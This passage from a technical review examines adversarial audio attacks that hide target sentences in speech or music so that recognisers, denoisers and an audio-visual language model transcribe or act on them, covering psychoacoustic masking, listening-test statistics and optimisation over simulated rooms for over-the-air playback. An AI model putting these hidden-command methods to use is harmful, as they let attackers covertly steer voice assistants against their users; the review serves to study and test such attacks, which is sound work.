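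The 1,000 recordings for which Lingvo output the exact target sentence came from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Each recording had a different target, and Lingvo received the altered versions as files. In one, the narrator describes a stranger as "a little cracked", but Lingvo outputs a sentence beginning "her regard shifted to the green stalks and leaves". The researchers kept the targets about as long as the spoken sentences because they considered it unrealistic to fit a much longer sentence into a short clip.

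Carlini and Wagner's method also reached every target on the 100 recordings that the team used for comparison, so the masking penalty did not make the attack more successful. It did make the perturbations less noticeable to listeners. But a penalty does not guarantee that the perturbations stay below the masking threshold, and the paper does not report how far the finished ones still exceed it.

### Thresholds with an allowance

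Schönherr and colleagues take their thresholds from MP3 compression. An MP3 encoder splits the sound into bands based on the Bark scale and calculates how much change in each band should go unnoticed. The attacker uses these thresholds to decide how much sound to add in each band. The researchers calculate them once, from the original recording, with the strongest point limited to 95 dB.

They scale each change that the search proposes instead of adding a penalty. For every frame and frequency, the software subtracts the level of the added sound from the threshold to get the headroom. It then adds an allowance, λ (lambda), and sets any negative result to zero. If the threshold is 40 dB and λ is 20 dB, an added sound at 30 dB has 10 dB of headroom, or 30 dB with the allowance. An added sound at 55 dB is over the threshold but still has 5 dB of the allowance left. At 65 dB nothing is left,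 and the software blocks further changes at that frame and frequency.

The software rescales these numbers to a range from 0 to 1 and multiplies each proposed change by the result. A second factor, larger where the threshold is high, directs changes towards the best-masked parts of the recording. The scaling slows or stops the perturbation's growth but doesn't remove what has already been added. Changes at one frequency also spread into neighbouring ones, so the perturbation can exceed the threshold even when λ is zero.

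The attack also requires a timing for each sound of the target sentence. A simple version spreads the sounds evenly over the recording. The full version uses forced alignment, a Kaldi procedure that finds the timing at which the target best fits the existing audio. With λ at 20 dB, forced alignment cut the average word error rate (WER) against the target from 64.3% to 36.4% and also reduced the audible noise by the team's own measure, evidently because a better fit leaves less for the perturbation to change.

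### The price of a tight limit

To measure the effect of λ, the team attacked Kaldi with 72 speech recordings and 70 pieces of music, using the same target sentence throughout. The table gives the WER against the target, so a low figure means that the attack worked. The last column is the average amount by which the added sound exceeded the thresholds, with points below them counted as zero. (The sign in the published formula is reversed, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

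| Allowance λ | WER, speech, 500 rounds | WER, speech, 1,000 rounds | WER, music, 500 rounds | Average excess, speech, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 1.79% | 1.04% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 3.93% | 8.16% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 5.00% | 13.89% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 7.50% | 22.74% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 22.32% | 31.77% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 76.96% | 60.07% | 4.70 dB |
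| 0 dB | 138.21% | 128.93% | 77.08% | 3.05 dB |

The attack is reliable only if the added sound is allowed to go well over the modelled threshold. An allowance of 20 dB lets the amplitude reach ten times the threshold value, and 40 dB lets it reach a hundred times. The average excess is much smaller than these limits, but even with λ at zero, the perturbations exceeded the thresholds by about 3 dB on average. The masking model therefore does not predict that the typical example in this experiment is inaudible, least of all at the settings that work best.

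Individual attacks did succeed with λ at zero. In a separate experiment, Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings and target sentences at random and ran each attack until Kaldi output the exact target or the search reached 5,000 rounds. They made 100 attempts for each setting and type of audio. Failures ranged from 2, for speech with λ at 40 dB, to 9, for music with λ at zero. These conditions were easier than those in the table because the team excluded pairs whose target was too long for the recording and allowed up to ten times as many rounds.

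Each extra round adds some noise. Among successful examples, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 21.8 dB with λ at 20 dB but 19.4 dB with λ at zero, so the stricter threshold led to a stronger perturbation overall. The researchers advise attackers to raise λ rather than continue with a very small one. However, the SNR does not account for masking, so the examples made with λ at zero may still be harder to hear.

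One member of the team later tried the same method on speech enhancers, which remove noise from recordings. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) describes attacks meant to change the words in the cleaned-up speech. The researchers transcribed the output with Whisper and measured the WER against the attacker's sentence. For one common type of enhancer and a fixed limit on the perturbation's total energy, the WER was 20% with λ at 40 or 20 dB, 49% at 10 dB and 137% at zero. The SNR again peaked at an intermediate setting, with 12.9 dB at λ = 20 dB and 7.9 dB at zero.

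These two experiments do not prove that a perturbation below the threshold must fail. Qin and colleagues reached every target while reducing the amount by which the perturbation exceeded the threshold, using a different recogniser and a much longer search. They do not report how much excess remained, so we cannot tell from their success rate how often an attack can stay entirely below the threshold.

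### Choosing a recording that masks well

The type of recording also affects how much an attacker can hide. With λ at 20 dB and 500 rounds, the average excess was 3.4 dB for music and 5.5 dB for speech. Schönherr and colleagues suggest using music or birdsong where possible, partly because the attack then doesn't have to suppress any spoken words.

Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, reverse the usual order. They first compute a sound that recognisers transcribe as the desired command, without any background recording, and then use a masking model to search for the music that covers it best. The attack does not require access to the target system. It worked on commercial speech services in 81.57% of attempts without music and 69.27% with it, so the music also masks some of what the recognisers need. Xu and colleagues report that most volunteers could not clearly make out the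 hidden command, though this does not mean that they heard nothing unusual.

### What the thresholds assume

The masking formulas summarise experiments with simple sounds. Schönherr and colleagues, for example, show the threshold for a test tone played with a single 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz. Speech has many constantly changing components, and a perturbation may too. For such sounds, adding up the energies of the individual thresholds is a convenient approximation. The formula for hearing in quiet describes an average listener, so someone with sharper hearing may detect a sound below the calculated threshold. Even an average listener sometimes detects a sound just below the threshold, and a perturbation that stays there throughout a ten-second clip gives them many chances to hear it.

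The comparison also treats each frequency separately, whereas the ear combines energy from nearby frequencies. Around 1,200 Hz, an auditory filter is about 154 Hz wide and covers about 20 of the STFT's frequencies. If the perturbation is just below the threshold at all of them, its total energy in the filter is about 11 dB higher than at any single frequency. A perturbation that passes the test at every frequency may therefore still be audible.

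Qin and colleagues also treat every masker as a tone, although noise-like maskers hide more than pure tones of the same level. This simplification lowers the calculated threshold wherever the speech is noisy, as in an "s", so the added sound must be quieter. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* treats the two kinds of masker separately, as the original MPEG audio standard does. This allows louder added sound but removes some of the margin that keeps people from hearing it.

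#### Playback volume

Scaling the strongest component to 96 dB assumes very loud playback. At the level of ordinary conversation, that component might reach the ear at 66 dB, 30 dB lower. In the worked example, the masker would then fall from 80 dB to 50 dB, and an added sound at the masking limit for 1,200 Hz would fall from 57 dB to 27 dB. But the formula gives a steeper slope for a 50 dB masker, which can hide sounds only up to 14 dB at 1,200 Hz. Turning the volume down would therefore leave the added sound 13 dB above the model's limit.

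Lower volume helps the attacker in pauses, where the limit is the threshold in quiet. A perturbation that meets this threshold at the assumed volume will be about 30 dB below it at the lower volume, and background noise in the room helps hide it further. The fixed scaling can therefore allow too much perturbation next to a strong component of the voice and too little in silence.

#### Averaged penalties

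An average over all frequencies can hide a large excess at one of them. With 1,025 frequencies in a frame, a component 20 dB over the threshold at a single frequency adds only 0.02 dB to the average. An excess of 0.02 dB at every frequency would raise the average by the same amount, but a listener is much more likely to notice the single component.

Qin and colleagues' actual calculation makes this worse in quiet passages. They compared energies instead of decibels because logarithms made the optimisation unstable. As a result, a sound 20 dB above a threshold of 57 dB adds about 160,000 times as much to the penalty as one 20 dB above a threshold of 5 dB, although the model puts both equally far above what people can hear. The penalty therefore pushes the search strongly to remove audible sound from loud passages, but only very weakly to remove it from pauses. At ordinary volume, much of the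 excess in pauses may still be inaudible, for the reason given above.

#### Time

Long frames also make the model overstate how far back in time masking reaches. If a steady vowel starts halfway through a 128-millisecond frame, the STFT shows it only about 6 dB below its full level, so the model applies nearly the full masking threshold to the 64 milliseconds before it. Overlapping frames reduce the problem, because an earlier frame that ends before the vowel usually contains some of the excess perturbation, but that frame contributes only one part of an averaged penalty.

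The MP3 calculation works with blocks of 576 samples, or 36 milliseconds at the usual sampling rate, so it blurs less over time. The calculation by Qin and colleagues also omits masking across time, in which a loud sound hides fainter ones just after it. The omission is cautious, because the attack does not deliberately rely on this effect.

### Newer models of hearing

The most thorough revision of these thresholds since 2024 comes from research on software that removes noise from speech. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* converts the audio to explicit sound levels instead of fixing the peak at 96 dB. It uses frames of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, and adds masking across time. The masking from a loud sound fades over the 100 milliseconds after it and over the 20 milliseconds before it. Where several thresholds apply to the same point, the paper uses the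 highest.

They then lower every threshold by 12 dB, because people had detected earlier attacks that relied on masking models. After each step of the search, the software reduces any component above its lowered threshold to that threshold and leaves its phase unchanged. This prevents a large excess at any one point, which an averaged penalty could allow if values elsewhere were small.

To see what each change contributed, the team attacked one denoiser, using one speech sample, under several kinds of limit. Without masking across time, they could lower the thresholds by only 8.4 dB for the same damage to the output, 3.6 dB less than with it. The thresholds of Qin and colleagues, with no reduction, gave the strongest attack, but the researchers judged its sound the most noticeable. In another sample, they heard crackling at a reduction of 8 dB, which disappeared with stricter limits.

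That judgement and a small listening study suggest that the revised model predicts audibility better than its predecessor. But the successful attacks only had to make the denoiser's output unintelligible, which is easier than producing a chosen sentence. When the team aimed for a chosen sentence, its automatic measure indicated success, but people could make out at most a faint, robotic trace of the words. The experiment therefore does not show that a targeted attack on a speech recogniser can succeed within such strict thresholds.

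Other recent work stays closer to the older approach. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) adds perturbations to recordings to protect them against speech-synthesis systems. It uses only frequency masking, with an averaged penalty. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) describes an attack that changes the explanation of a model's decision but not the decision itself. The attack combines a penalty on energy above the masking threshold with a cap on the largest sample.

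Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, changes the penalty calculation by squaring the excess at each point, summing the squares and taking the square root. One component 20 dB over the threshold gives a penalty of 20, while twenty components 1 dB over it give about 4.5. A simple average would be the same in both cases. He planned to raise the weight of the penalty to 1, but the number of rounds needed grew exponentially, and he stopped after 10,000 rounds, which took just over two days. The highest weight in his playback tests was 0.15. The masked perturbations were harder to notice, but people still heard them as noise. Protopopov designed them to survive a loudspeaker and a microphone, which is harder than fooling a recogniser with a file.

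A more realistic model of the ear could replace the threshold formulas. *How to train your ears* (2024) is about neural networks that emulate detailed auditory models over a wide range of sound levels and for mild to severe hearing loss. An attacker could in principle compare the simulated ear's responses to the original and altered recordings, and adjust the perturbation until the responses match. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* instead uses a perceptual model trained to evaluate how similar pieces of music sound. The attacks described here still use the MP3-style formulas, whose predictions assume an average listener and a particular volume.

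## Listening tests: what people notice

A masking model predicts what an average listener will not hear, and only listening tests can show whether the prediction is right. The results of these tests depend heavily on what the listeners are asked.

### Three questions about the same recordings

Qin and colleagues took 100 of the recordings they had altered with their masking penalty. For comparison, they used Carlini and Wagner's method to hide the same target sentences in the same recordings. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. Each person did 20 tasks of a single type and could replay the clips. The researchers included a few tasks with an obvious answer and excluded the three people who got these wrong.

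Some participants heard one clip at a time and said whether it had any background noise, such as static, echoes or people talking. The researchers consider this task the closest to a real attack. Others heard two versions of a recording, knew that one was a modified copy of the other, and chose the more natural one. The rest heard two clips and said whether they were identical.

| Version of the recording | Heard alone: listeners reported noise | Heard with the original: listeners called the two identical |
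|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 85% |
| Masked perturbation | 23% | 76% |
| Carlini and Wagner's perturbation | 66% | 24% |

When choosing between two versions, people preferred the original to the masked version 66% of the time and to Carlini and Wagner's version 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. They preferred the masked version to Carlini and Wagner's 83% of the time.

In the single-clip tests, the masked perturbations went largely unnoticed, with only four more reports of noise per hundred clips than the originals. They were still detectable when people compared the two versions, since people would have chosen each equally often if both had sounded the same. The 66% may understate how often people heard a difference, because a listener can hear one and prefer the altered clip.

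Qin and colleagues call their examples "effectively imperceptible". They point out that participants could replay the clips and practise on 20 of them in a row, and that people did about 3% better in the second half. A victim could not replay the audio or practise. This is a good argument that the perturbations go unnoticed, but the researchers define "imperceptible" as impossible to tell from the original, and the participants' score of 66% is too high to meet that definition.

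### From percentages to sensitivity

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, because guessing gives 50% in a two-way choice and some people report noise much more readily than others. Hearing researchers therefore convert the percentages into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"). They assume that a listener's impression of how noisy a clip is varies from one playing to the next, following a bell curve, and that an audible perturbation shifts the whole curve upward. The value of d′ is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation of the curve. A listener who cannot hear the perturbation has a d′ of 0.

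In a two-way choice, the listener picks the clip that seems less noisy. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single impression, so the chance of a correct choice is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve below v. Solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 · z(share correct),

where z is the inverse of Φ. For the masked perturbations, 66% correct gives z = 0.41 and a d′ of about 0.6. For Carlini and Wagner's, 82% correct gives z = 0.92 and a d′ of about 1.3. Researchers often treat a d′ of 1, or 76% correct, as the point where a difference becomes detectable.

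For single clips, d′ is z(share of altered clips reported as noisy) − z(share of clean clips reported as noisy). It is again about 1.3 for Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, but only 0.14 for the masked ones. Hearing the original therefore helped people little in detecting Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, beyond the usual benefit of having two clips to choose from, but it raised d′ for the masked ones about fourfold. People apparently recognise the unmasked noise without a comparison, but take the masked perturbation for part of the recording until they can compare it with the original. All these values are averages over many people and clips, so the best listeners may do considerably better.

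### A similar test with worse results for the attacker

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* reports a test that put nearly the same questions to 25 of the researchers' colleagues and friends. They called the original recordings clean 82% of the time, the masked versions 36%, and versions made without masking 14%. They judged the masked version identical to the original in 44% of comparisons, against 90% when the two clips were the same. When asked which of two clips was the original, they were right 80% of the time for both kinds of attack.

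People's answers on single clips give the masked perturbations a d′ of about 1.3, as high as Carlini and Wagner's in the earlier test. This could be because the attack targeted a different recogniser and its masking model allows louder additions beside noise-like speech sounds. The question also mentioned manipulations, which may have made people more suspicious. Each person judged only two clips of each kind, so each percentage is based on 50 answers. The 80%, for example, has a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 91%.

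Even so, the experiment gives good evidence that masking works. Across all the examples the team produced, the average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 7.1 dB with masking and 22.7 dB without it. The masked perturbations had about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech, yet listeners ranked the masked examples best of four attacks for quality and called them clean more than twice as often as the unmasked ones.

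### Why "no significant difference" does not prove equality

Qin and colleagues report that the difference between 23% and 19% is not statistically significant, and conclude that people do not find the masked examples any noisier than clean recordings. But a non-significant result means only that chance could easily produce a difference that large. The true difference may still be well above zero, and a small test will often miss it.

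The 77 remaining participants gave about 1,500 answers. If these fell evenly across the tasks and types of clip, each percentage comes from about 170 answers, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +13 percentage points. The data are compatible with anything from a perturbation that nobody notices to one that about one listener in eight notices. If the perturbation really raised reports of noise from 19% to 27%, a test of this size would miss the effect more than half the time.

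To support a claim of equality, researchers can choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below it. Ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points from 19% would take about 760 independent answers for each kind of clip.

*Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (University of the Basque Country, 2021) reports that 36 listeners often detected perturbations that the usual distortion measures rated as undetectable. An earlier version with 18 people included an ABX test, in which the listener says which of two clips a third one repeats. Participants were right 97% of the time for quiet recordings of spoken commands, 92% for medium ones and 56% for loud ones. The researchers concluded that people could not distinguish the loud perturbed clips from the originals, but the 56% figure comes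 from only 36 answers and has a 95% interval of 38% to 72%.

ABX scores also look closer to guessing than scores in a two-way choice. In a standard model of the task,

share correct = Φ(d′/√2) · Φ(d′/2) + Φ(−d′/√2) · Φ(−d′/2).

The first product is the chance that the listener correctly identifies both which of the first two clips is altered and whether X is altered. The second is the chance that the listener gets both wrong, in which case the errors cancel and the answer is right. A d′ of 0.58 gives 66% correct answers in a two-way choice but only 54% in an ABX test. The interval for loud recordings extends up to 72%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, higher than for Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. The result is therefore consistent with either an inaudible perturbation or an obvious one.

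### Transcription and sound quality

Schönherr and colleagues had more control over what people heard because they ran their tests in a soundproofed chamber, with headphones. In one test, 22 people typed out what they heard in 21 clips, which they could replay as often as they liked. Nine clips were original recordings, nine were altered, and three contained only the perturbation.

The word error rate (WER) was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. Both are fairly high because none of the listeners was a native English speaker and the sentences, from *The Wall Street Journal*, were difficult. The listeners' transcripts had a WER far above 100% when compared with the hidden sentence. The few words that matched were common ones, such as "is" and "the", that also occurred in the spoken sentence. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation alone.

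Transcription tests are good evidence that the original speech stays intelligible and that people do not understand the hidden words. They do not show whether people notice the perturbation, because people can transcribe speech perfectly through an obvious hiss. In the test with 25 colleagues and friends, everyone transcribed the spoken sentence correctly in every version, including those made without masking, which no one had judged identical to the original. Three people heard other words in the background, and one of them, listening to an unmasked clip, correctly identified "please" from the target sentence "Please open the door".

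Schönherr's team measured sound quality with MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor). Listeners hear the labelled original and rate several unlabelled versions from 0 to 100, where scores above 80 count as excellent. One unlabelled version is the original again (the hidden reference), and another is deliberately poor (the anchor). In this test, the anchor was an adversarial example made without masking thresholds. In the other versions, the perturbation could exceed the thresholds by 0, 20 or 40 dB. Thirty people rated nine sets of clips, three each of speech, music and birdsong.

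MUSHRA's rules exclude anyone who gives the hidden reference less than 90 points in more than 15% of the sets, and anyone who gives the anchor more than 90 that often. With nine sets, two such ratings are enough to exclude a listener. Three people were excluded. The other 27 almost always gave the hidden original 100 points and usually gave the altered versions less, so they could hear a difference. In one set of birdsong, however, the masked versions often scored above 80, close to the original. All the masked versions scored significantly higher than the anchor, so the thresholds did improve the sound.

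MUSHRA can provide evidence against a claim that a perturbation is undetectable, but it is a poor way to support one. A listener who hears no difference will give every version 100 points, including the anchor, and the rules then exclude that listener. Audio engineers use MUSHRA mainly to compare versions with clear flaws, and have other tests for very small flaws.

Schönherr and colleagues reply that victims normally don't have the original for comparison. But neither of the team's tests measured whether people notice anything wrong when they hear only the altered clip.

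### When people understand more than they can write down

Transcription tests can make hidden speech seem less intelligible than it is. Lepori and Firestone showed this with the noise-like voice commands that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2016. Software makes these commands from synthetic speech by removing features that the recogniser does not use and squeezing each speech sound into as few frames as possible. The recogniser CMU Sphinx can still transcribe the result. In the original tests of this version, no listener could transcribe the commands, and Carlini and colleagues reported that people did not believe the audio was speech.

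Lepori and Firestone used the same method on 54 familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine". They played each clip forwards and backwards and asked listeners which version contained English. Reversal leaves a clip's length, loudness and overall mix of frequencies unchanged, so listeners had to rely on the patterns of speech. They chose correctly 70.6% of the time, and 63.8% in a repeat of the experiment.

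When other participants heard one clip at a time and said whether it was speech, they were right 62.2% of the time, compared with 70.6% in the two-clip task. More than half of this drop comes from the change of task. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.77 with two clips and 0.62 with one, and a d′ of 0.62 would give 67% accuracy with two clips. In further experiments, people chose the missing last word of a phrase from two options with 67.6% accuracy and the answer to a spoken sum with 64.6% accuracy.

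The results show that asking people to write down what they hear is a weak test. People who cannot write down any words may still have heard speech and understood some of it, and a forced choice can reveal this. But the results do not show that people understand masked perturbations. A noise-like command is a damaged recording of a voice speaking the command, and the recogniser transcribes what the voice said, whereas a masked perturbation need not contain any trace of a voice speaking the target sentence.

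Schönherr's listeners heard no speech in the isolated perturbation, which suggests that there was little to understand. But they only had to type what they heard, the kind of test that Lepori and Firestone criticise. A more sensitive test would play the altered recording and ask which of two sentences the attacker had hidden in it. If people chose correctly more than half the time, they would be picking up some of the hidden sentence.

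### Plausible audio

An attacker may not need to make the perturbation inaudible. Travers and colleagues, who attack software that identifies speakers, aim for what they call plausibility, a weaker requirement than imperceptibility. Plausible audio can have audible flaws as long as listeners accept it as an ordinary recording. Phone calls and online videos often contain hiss, echo and compression noise, and few people suspect an attack when they hear it. This lets the attacker use a louder perturbation. Travers and colleagues accept more distortion than earlier attacks in order to also satisfy the constraints of the processing before the neural network.

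One team tested plausibility on Mechanical Turk, after briefly training the participants, but argues that such a study cannot settle whether audio is imperceptible. Researchers have little control over online participants' hearing or equipment, so testing imperceptibility requires a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. The same criticism applies to the online tests by Qin and colleagues. Noisy rooms and cheap headphones tend to hide perturbations, so the finding that people could tell the masked examples from the originals is more reliable than the finding that they seldom noticed noise in single clips.

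A hiss that nobody would question on a phone call may stand out in a studio recording, and a listener who expects an attack is harder to fool. In the *GhostPrefix* study, listeners rated how natural and how unusual computed sounds seemed when played among everyday clips such as traffic noise, alarms and door knocks. The researchers had described every clip as a normal recording, so the listeners had less reason to find anything odd. That is a reasonable way to imitate an unsuspecting victim, but it cannot show how the sounds would seem to someone on guard, or in a place where such noises are unexpected.

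### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent listening tests involve attacks on systems other than speech recognisers. The most careful is an ABX test of an attack on denoising software, reported in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* The 15 expert listeners judged 12 pairs of five-second clips and were right 59% of the time.

If all 180 answers were independent, guessing would produce a score that high only about once in a hundred experiments. But everyone heard the same 12 pairs, so one easy pair could add as many as 15 correct answers, and one perceptive participant could add as many as 12. The researchers used a statistical method that allows for both effects and found a lower limit of 47.8% for the true average, so they could not rule out guessing. They describe the result as preliminary support for imperceptibility.

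The same result is also compatible with clearly audible perturbations. In the ABX model, 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, higher than the 0.6 for Qin's masked examples. Participants may also have differed widely. If twelve guessed and three were right 95% of the time, the average would be 59%. The researchers found substantial variation between participants and between clips.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested ordinary speech, added to video soundtracks at various volumes, rather than a computed perturbation. The speech was meant to mislead Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about video and audio. Sixteen people rated clips from 30 videos.

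| Volume setting of the added voice | Ratings that reported the voice | Ratings that reported understanding every word | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

The table shows that at the 0.25 setting, listeners reported hearing a voice in most ratings but understanding all of it in very few. It also suggests how much an attacker gains by computing the added sound. At the setting where people usually missed the voice, attack success rose by only 3.6 points. Qin's masked examples, which people also seldom noticed, produced the exact target sentence every time. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ.

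Listeners clearly heard the attacks in *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), which were meant to change the quality score that software gave to speech without changing how the speech sounded. Fourteen people each rated 80 clips, and their ratings of attacked and original clips differed by far more than chance could explain. The researchers concluded that an attack on this software could not fully preserve quality. The study also shows that a small group can be enough to detect a difference if the difference is large and each person rates many clips.

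The same ratings had a correlation of 0.90 across clips with the software estimate PESQ. This supports using PESQ to compare attacks that people can hear. It is weaker support for using PESQ on perturbations near the limit of hearing, because a measure that separates good clips from bad ones may still fail to distinguish an inaudible change from a barely audible one.

Other recent work relies partly or wholly on such software. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), about four hours of altered Polish speech with an SNR of 27 dB scored 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility but only 3.0 out of about 4.5 on PESQ. The researchers attribute the lower score to a steady hiss between words, which they say people may faintly hear. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes a tool that alters people's recordings to stop speech recognisers from transcribing them. On NISQA, a neural network that predicts quality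 ratings, the tool's output scored higher than rival methods' output but lower than clean audio, which averaged 3.99.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes an attack on software that turns speech into symbols for a language model. In its listening test, 20 volunteers compared altered clips with the originals and rated the sound quality, the words and the speaker's voice from 0 to 5. To judge from these ratings whether the changes are inaudible, researchers would also need the same listeners' scores for an exact copy of the original.

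### What a decisive test would need

Each of the better studies has an important weakness. Schönherr's team used a soundproofed chamber but asked for transcriptions and quality ratings. The denoising researchers recruited experts but let them listen on their own devices. Qin's team used a forced choice but could not control playback.

To test decisively whether a perturbation is undetectable, researchers would have to measure the sound level at the ear, because masking thresholds depend on it, and repeat the test at several volumes. The room would have to be quiet enough for listeners to hear anything added to the pauses. Researchers would choose the clips at random from all the examples that fool the recogniser, because the ones that sound best are not representative.

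The listeners would need training, because otherwise a poor score may mean only that they did not know what to listen for. They could begin with the perturbation loud enough to be obvious, then practise at lower levels, learning after each answer whether they were right. In the test, they would hear the original and the altered clip in random order and have to say which was altered, even when unsure. Requiring a choice keeps differences in how readily people report noise from affecting the scores.

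A listening test needs more trials to rule out a smaller ability to hear the perturbation. If a listener is guessing, about 155 trials give a good chance of showing that the true score is below 60%, and about 620 give the same chance of showing that it is below 55%. These figures are per listener, because an average can hide a few people who hear the perturbation easily.

Researchers could also measure the safety margin by amplifying the perturbation in steps until listeners reach a d′ of 1. If that took a 10 dB boost, the original perturbation would be 10 dB below those listeners' detection threshold. A margin is more informative than a failure to hear the perturbation at one level, and measuring it does not require proving that a difference is zero.

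Testing whether people notice a perturbation in ordinary use requires a separate experiment with different participants. Training or a long series of clips would spoil the test, because people who have heard one odd recording start listening for the next. Each person should hear only a few clips, some clean and some altered, while using them for another task, such as answering questions about what the speaker said. The researchers should wait until afterwards to ask whether anything sounded wrong. Because each person would give so few answers, collecting the 760 or so needed for each kind of clip would take several hundred participants.

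## Playback tests: rooms, microphones and ultrasound

To reach a voice assistant in someone's home, an adversarial example has to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. Carlini and Wagner's examples don't work after playback, and neither do the masked ones that listeners seldom noticed. Researchers have since made examples that sometimes do, but these are usually much easier to hear.

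### What a room does to a faint sound

Sound travels from a loudspeaker to a microphone directly and also by way of the walls, ceiling and furniture. If the loudspeaker plays a single click, the microphone records the click and then a series of echoes. That recording is the room impulse response, h. Every sample of a longer recording sets off the same echoes, so the microphone picks up the sum

x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m),

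taken over the current sample and the earlier ones whose echoes have not yet died away. Mathematicians call this operation convolution, and Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, use it to model playback.

Suppose a room has one echo, which travels 86 centimetres further than the direct sound and arrives with half its amplitude. The echo is 2.5 milliseconds late, or 40 samples, so x_h(n) = x(n) + 0.5 · x(n − 40). At 1,200 Hz the delay is exactly three cycles, and the echo raises the level by 3.5 dB. At 1,000 Hz it is two and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and lowers the level by 6 dB. A real room has thousands of echoes, and their pattern changes if someone moves the microphone a few centimetres.

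At any one frequency, a room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation equally. But it changes the balance between frequencies, on which the attack may depend, and fills the pauses in the speech with echoes. A room's reverberation time is the time its echoes take to fall by 60 dB. If that is half a second, echoes fall by 12 dB every tenth of a second, so a tenth of a second after a 60 dB vowel stops, its echoes may still be near 48 dB, well above a perturbation at 30 dB. The attack can then no longer exploit the quiet in these pauses, where logarithmic features would otherwise respond most to a faint addition.

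Background noise also damages these attacks, because a perturbation like Carlini and Wagner's is only about 29 dB when the audio is played at conversational volume. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, measured 36 dB of noise even in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. That noise is spread across many frequencies, so a perturbation concentrated at a few of them may still be louder than the noise at those frequencies.

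Loudspeakers and microphones also respond unevenly to different frequencies, and they distort loud sounds. When Szurley and Kolter put the microphone close to the loudspeaker, the microphone overloaded and cut off the peaks of the waveform, including anything the attack had added there. After playback, the recogniser's frames can also begin at any point in the audio, whereas an attacker who submits a file knows where each frame will begin.

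A room's echoes and noise also reach the listener, so they may help hide a perturbation. The listening tests described below don't measure this, because people heard the files on their own headphones or loudspeakers.

### Searching over many rooms

An attacker rarely knows the exact impulse response of the victim's room. The usual answer is to look for one perturbation that works in many rooms, by minimising

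the average over rooms h of loss(h ∗ (x + δ), target),

where ∗ stands for convolution and a limit or penalty keeps δ small. The method comes from work on images. As Schönherr and colleagues recount, researchers printed a plastic turtle that an image recogniser took for a rifle from almost every angle, because they had optimised its surface over many views.

Software can simulate the rooms from their dimensions, their reverberation times and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Convolution is easy to include in the search, because changing sample m of the file changes sample n of the simulated recording by h(n − m) times as much. The software can therefore calculate how changing each sample of the file would affect the loss, as it does without a room. It usually tries different rooms in each round. Over many rounds, changes that help in most rooms accumulate, and changes that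 help in one room but hurt in another tend to cancel.

A perturbation optimised for too few rooms fits those rooms and fails elsewhere. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* compares several ways to make audio that a recogniser transcribes as "Please open the door". In new simulated rooms, examples made with a fixed set of 32 room impulse responses produced the exact target 14% to 18% of the time. A set of 128 raised this to between 46% and 48%, and using new responses in every round raised it to 86%.

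### The price of robustness in simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues optimised their examples over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others drawn from the same distribution. They used 100 recordings. Even without an attack, the Lingvo recogniser transcribed only 31% of the recordings in these rooms with no errors, and its word error rate (WER) was 15.4%.

"Robust" in the table means optimised over many rooms. For the masked versions, the team also penalised sound above the masking threshold.

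| Version | Exact target in simulated rooms | Listeners reported noise | Listeners picked out the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | – | 6% | – |
| Masked, made for files | 0% | 23%* | 66% |
| Robust | 63% | 100% | 97% |
| Robust and masked | 50% | 83% | 89% |

*From a separate test, in which listeners reported noise in 19% of clean clips.

The results show a trade-off between withstanding room acoustics and going unheard. Listeners judged the masked robust examples less distorted than the unmasked robust ones 91% of the time, but masking lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, and most listeners still heard noise. Allowing a slightly higher peak in the unmasked perturbation raised the success rate from 63% to 65%.

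The 50% success rate probably also overstates how well the masked attack works. The researchers could make only 81% of the robust examples less perceptible while keeping them robust. The other 19% never succeeded in eight randomly chosen training rooms at once during the second stage of the search. If the 50% covers only the 81%, as the paper's wording suggests, counting the rest as failures lowers the rate to about 40%.

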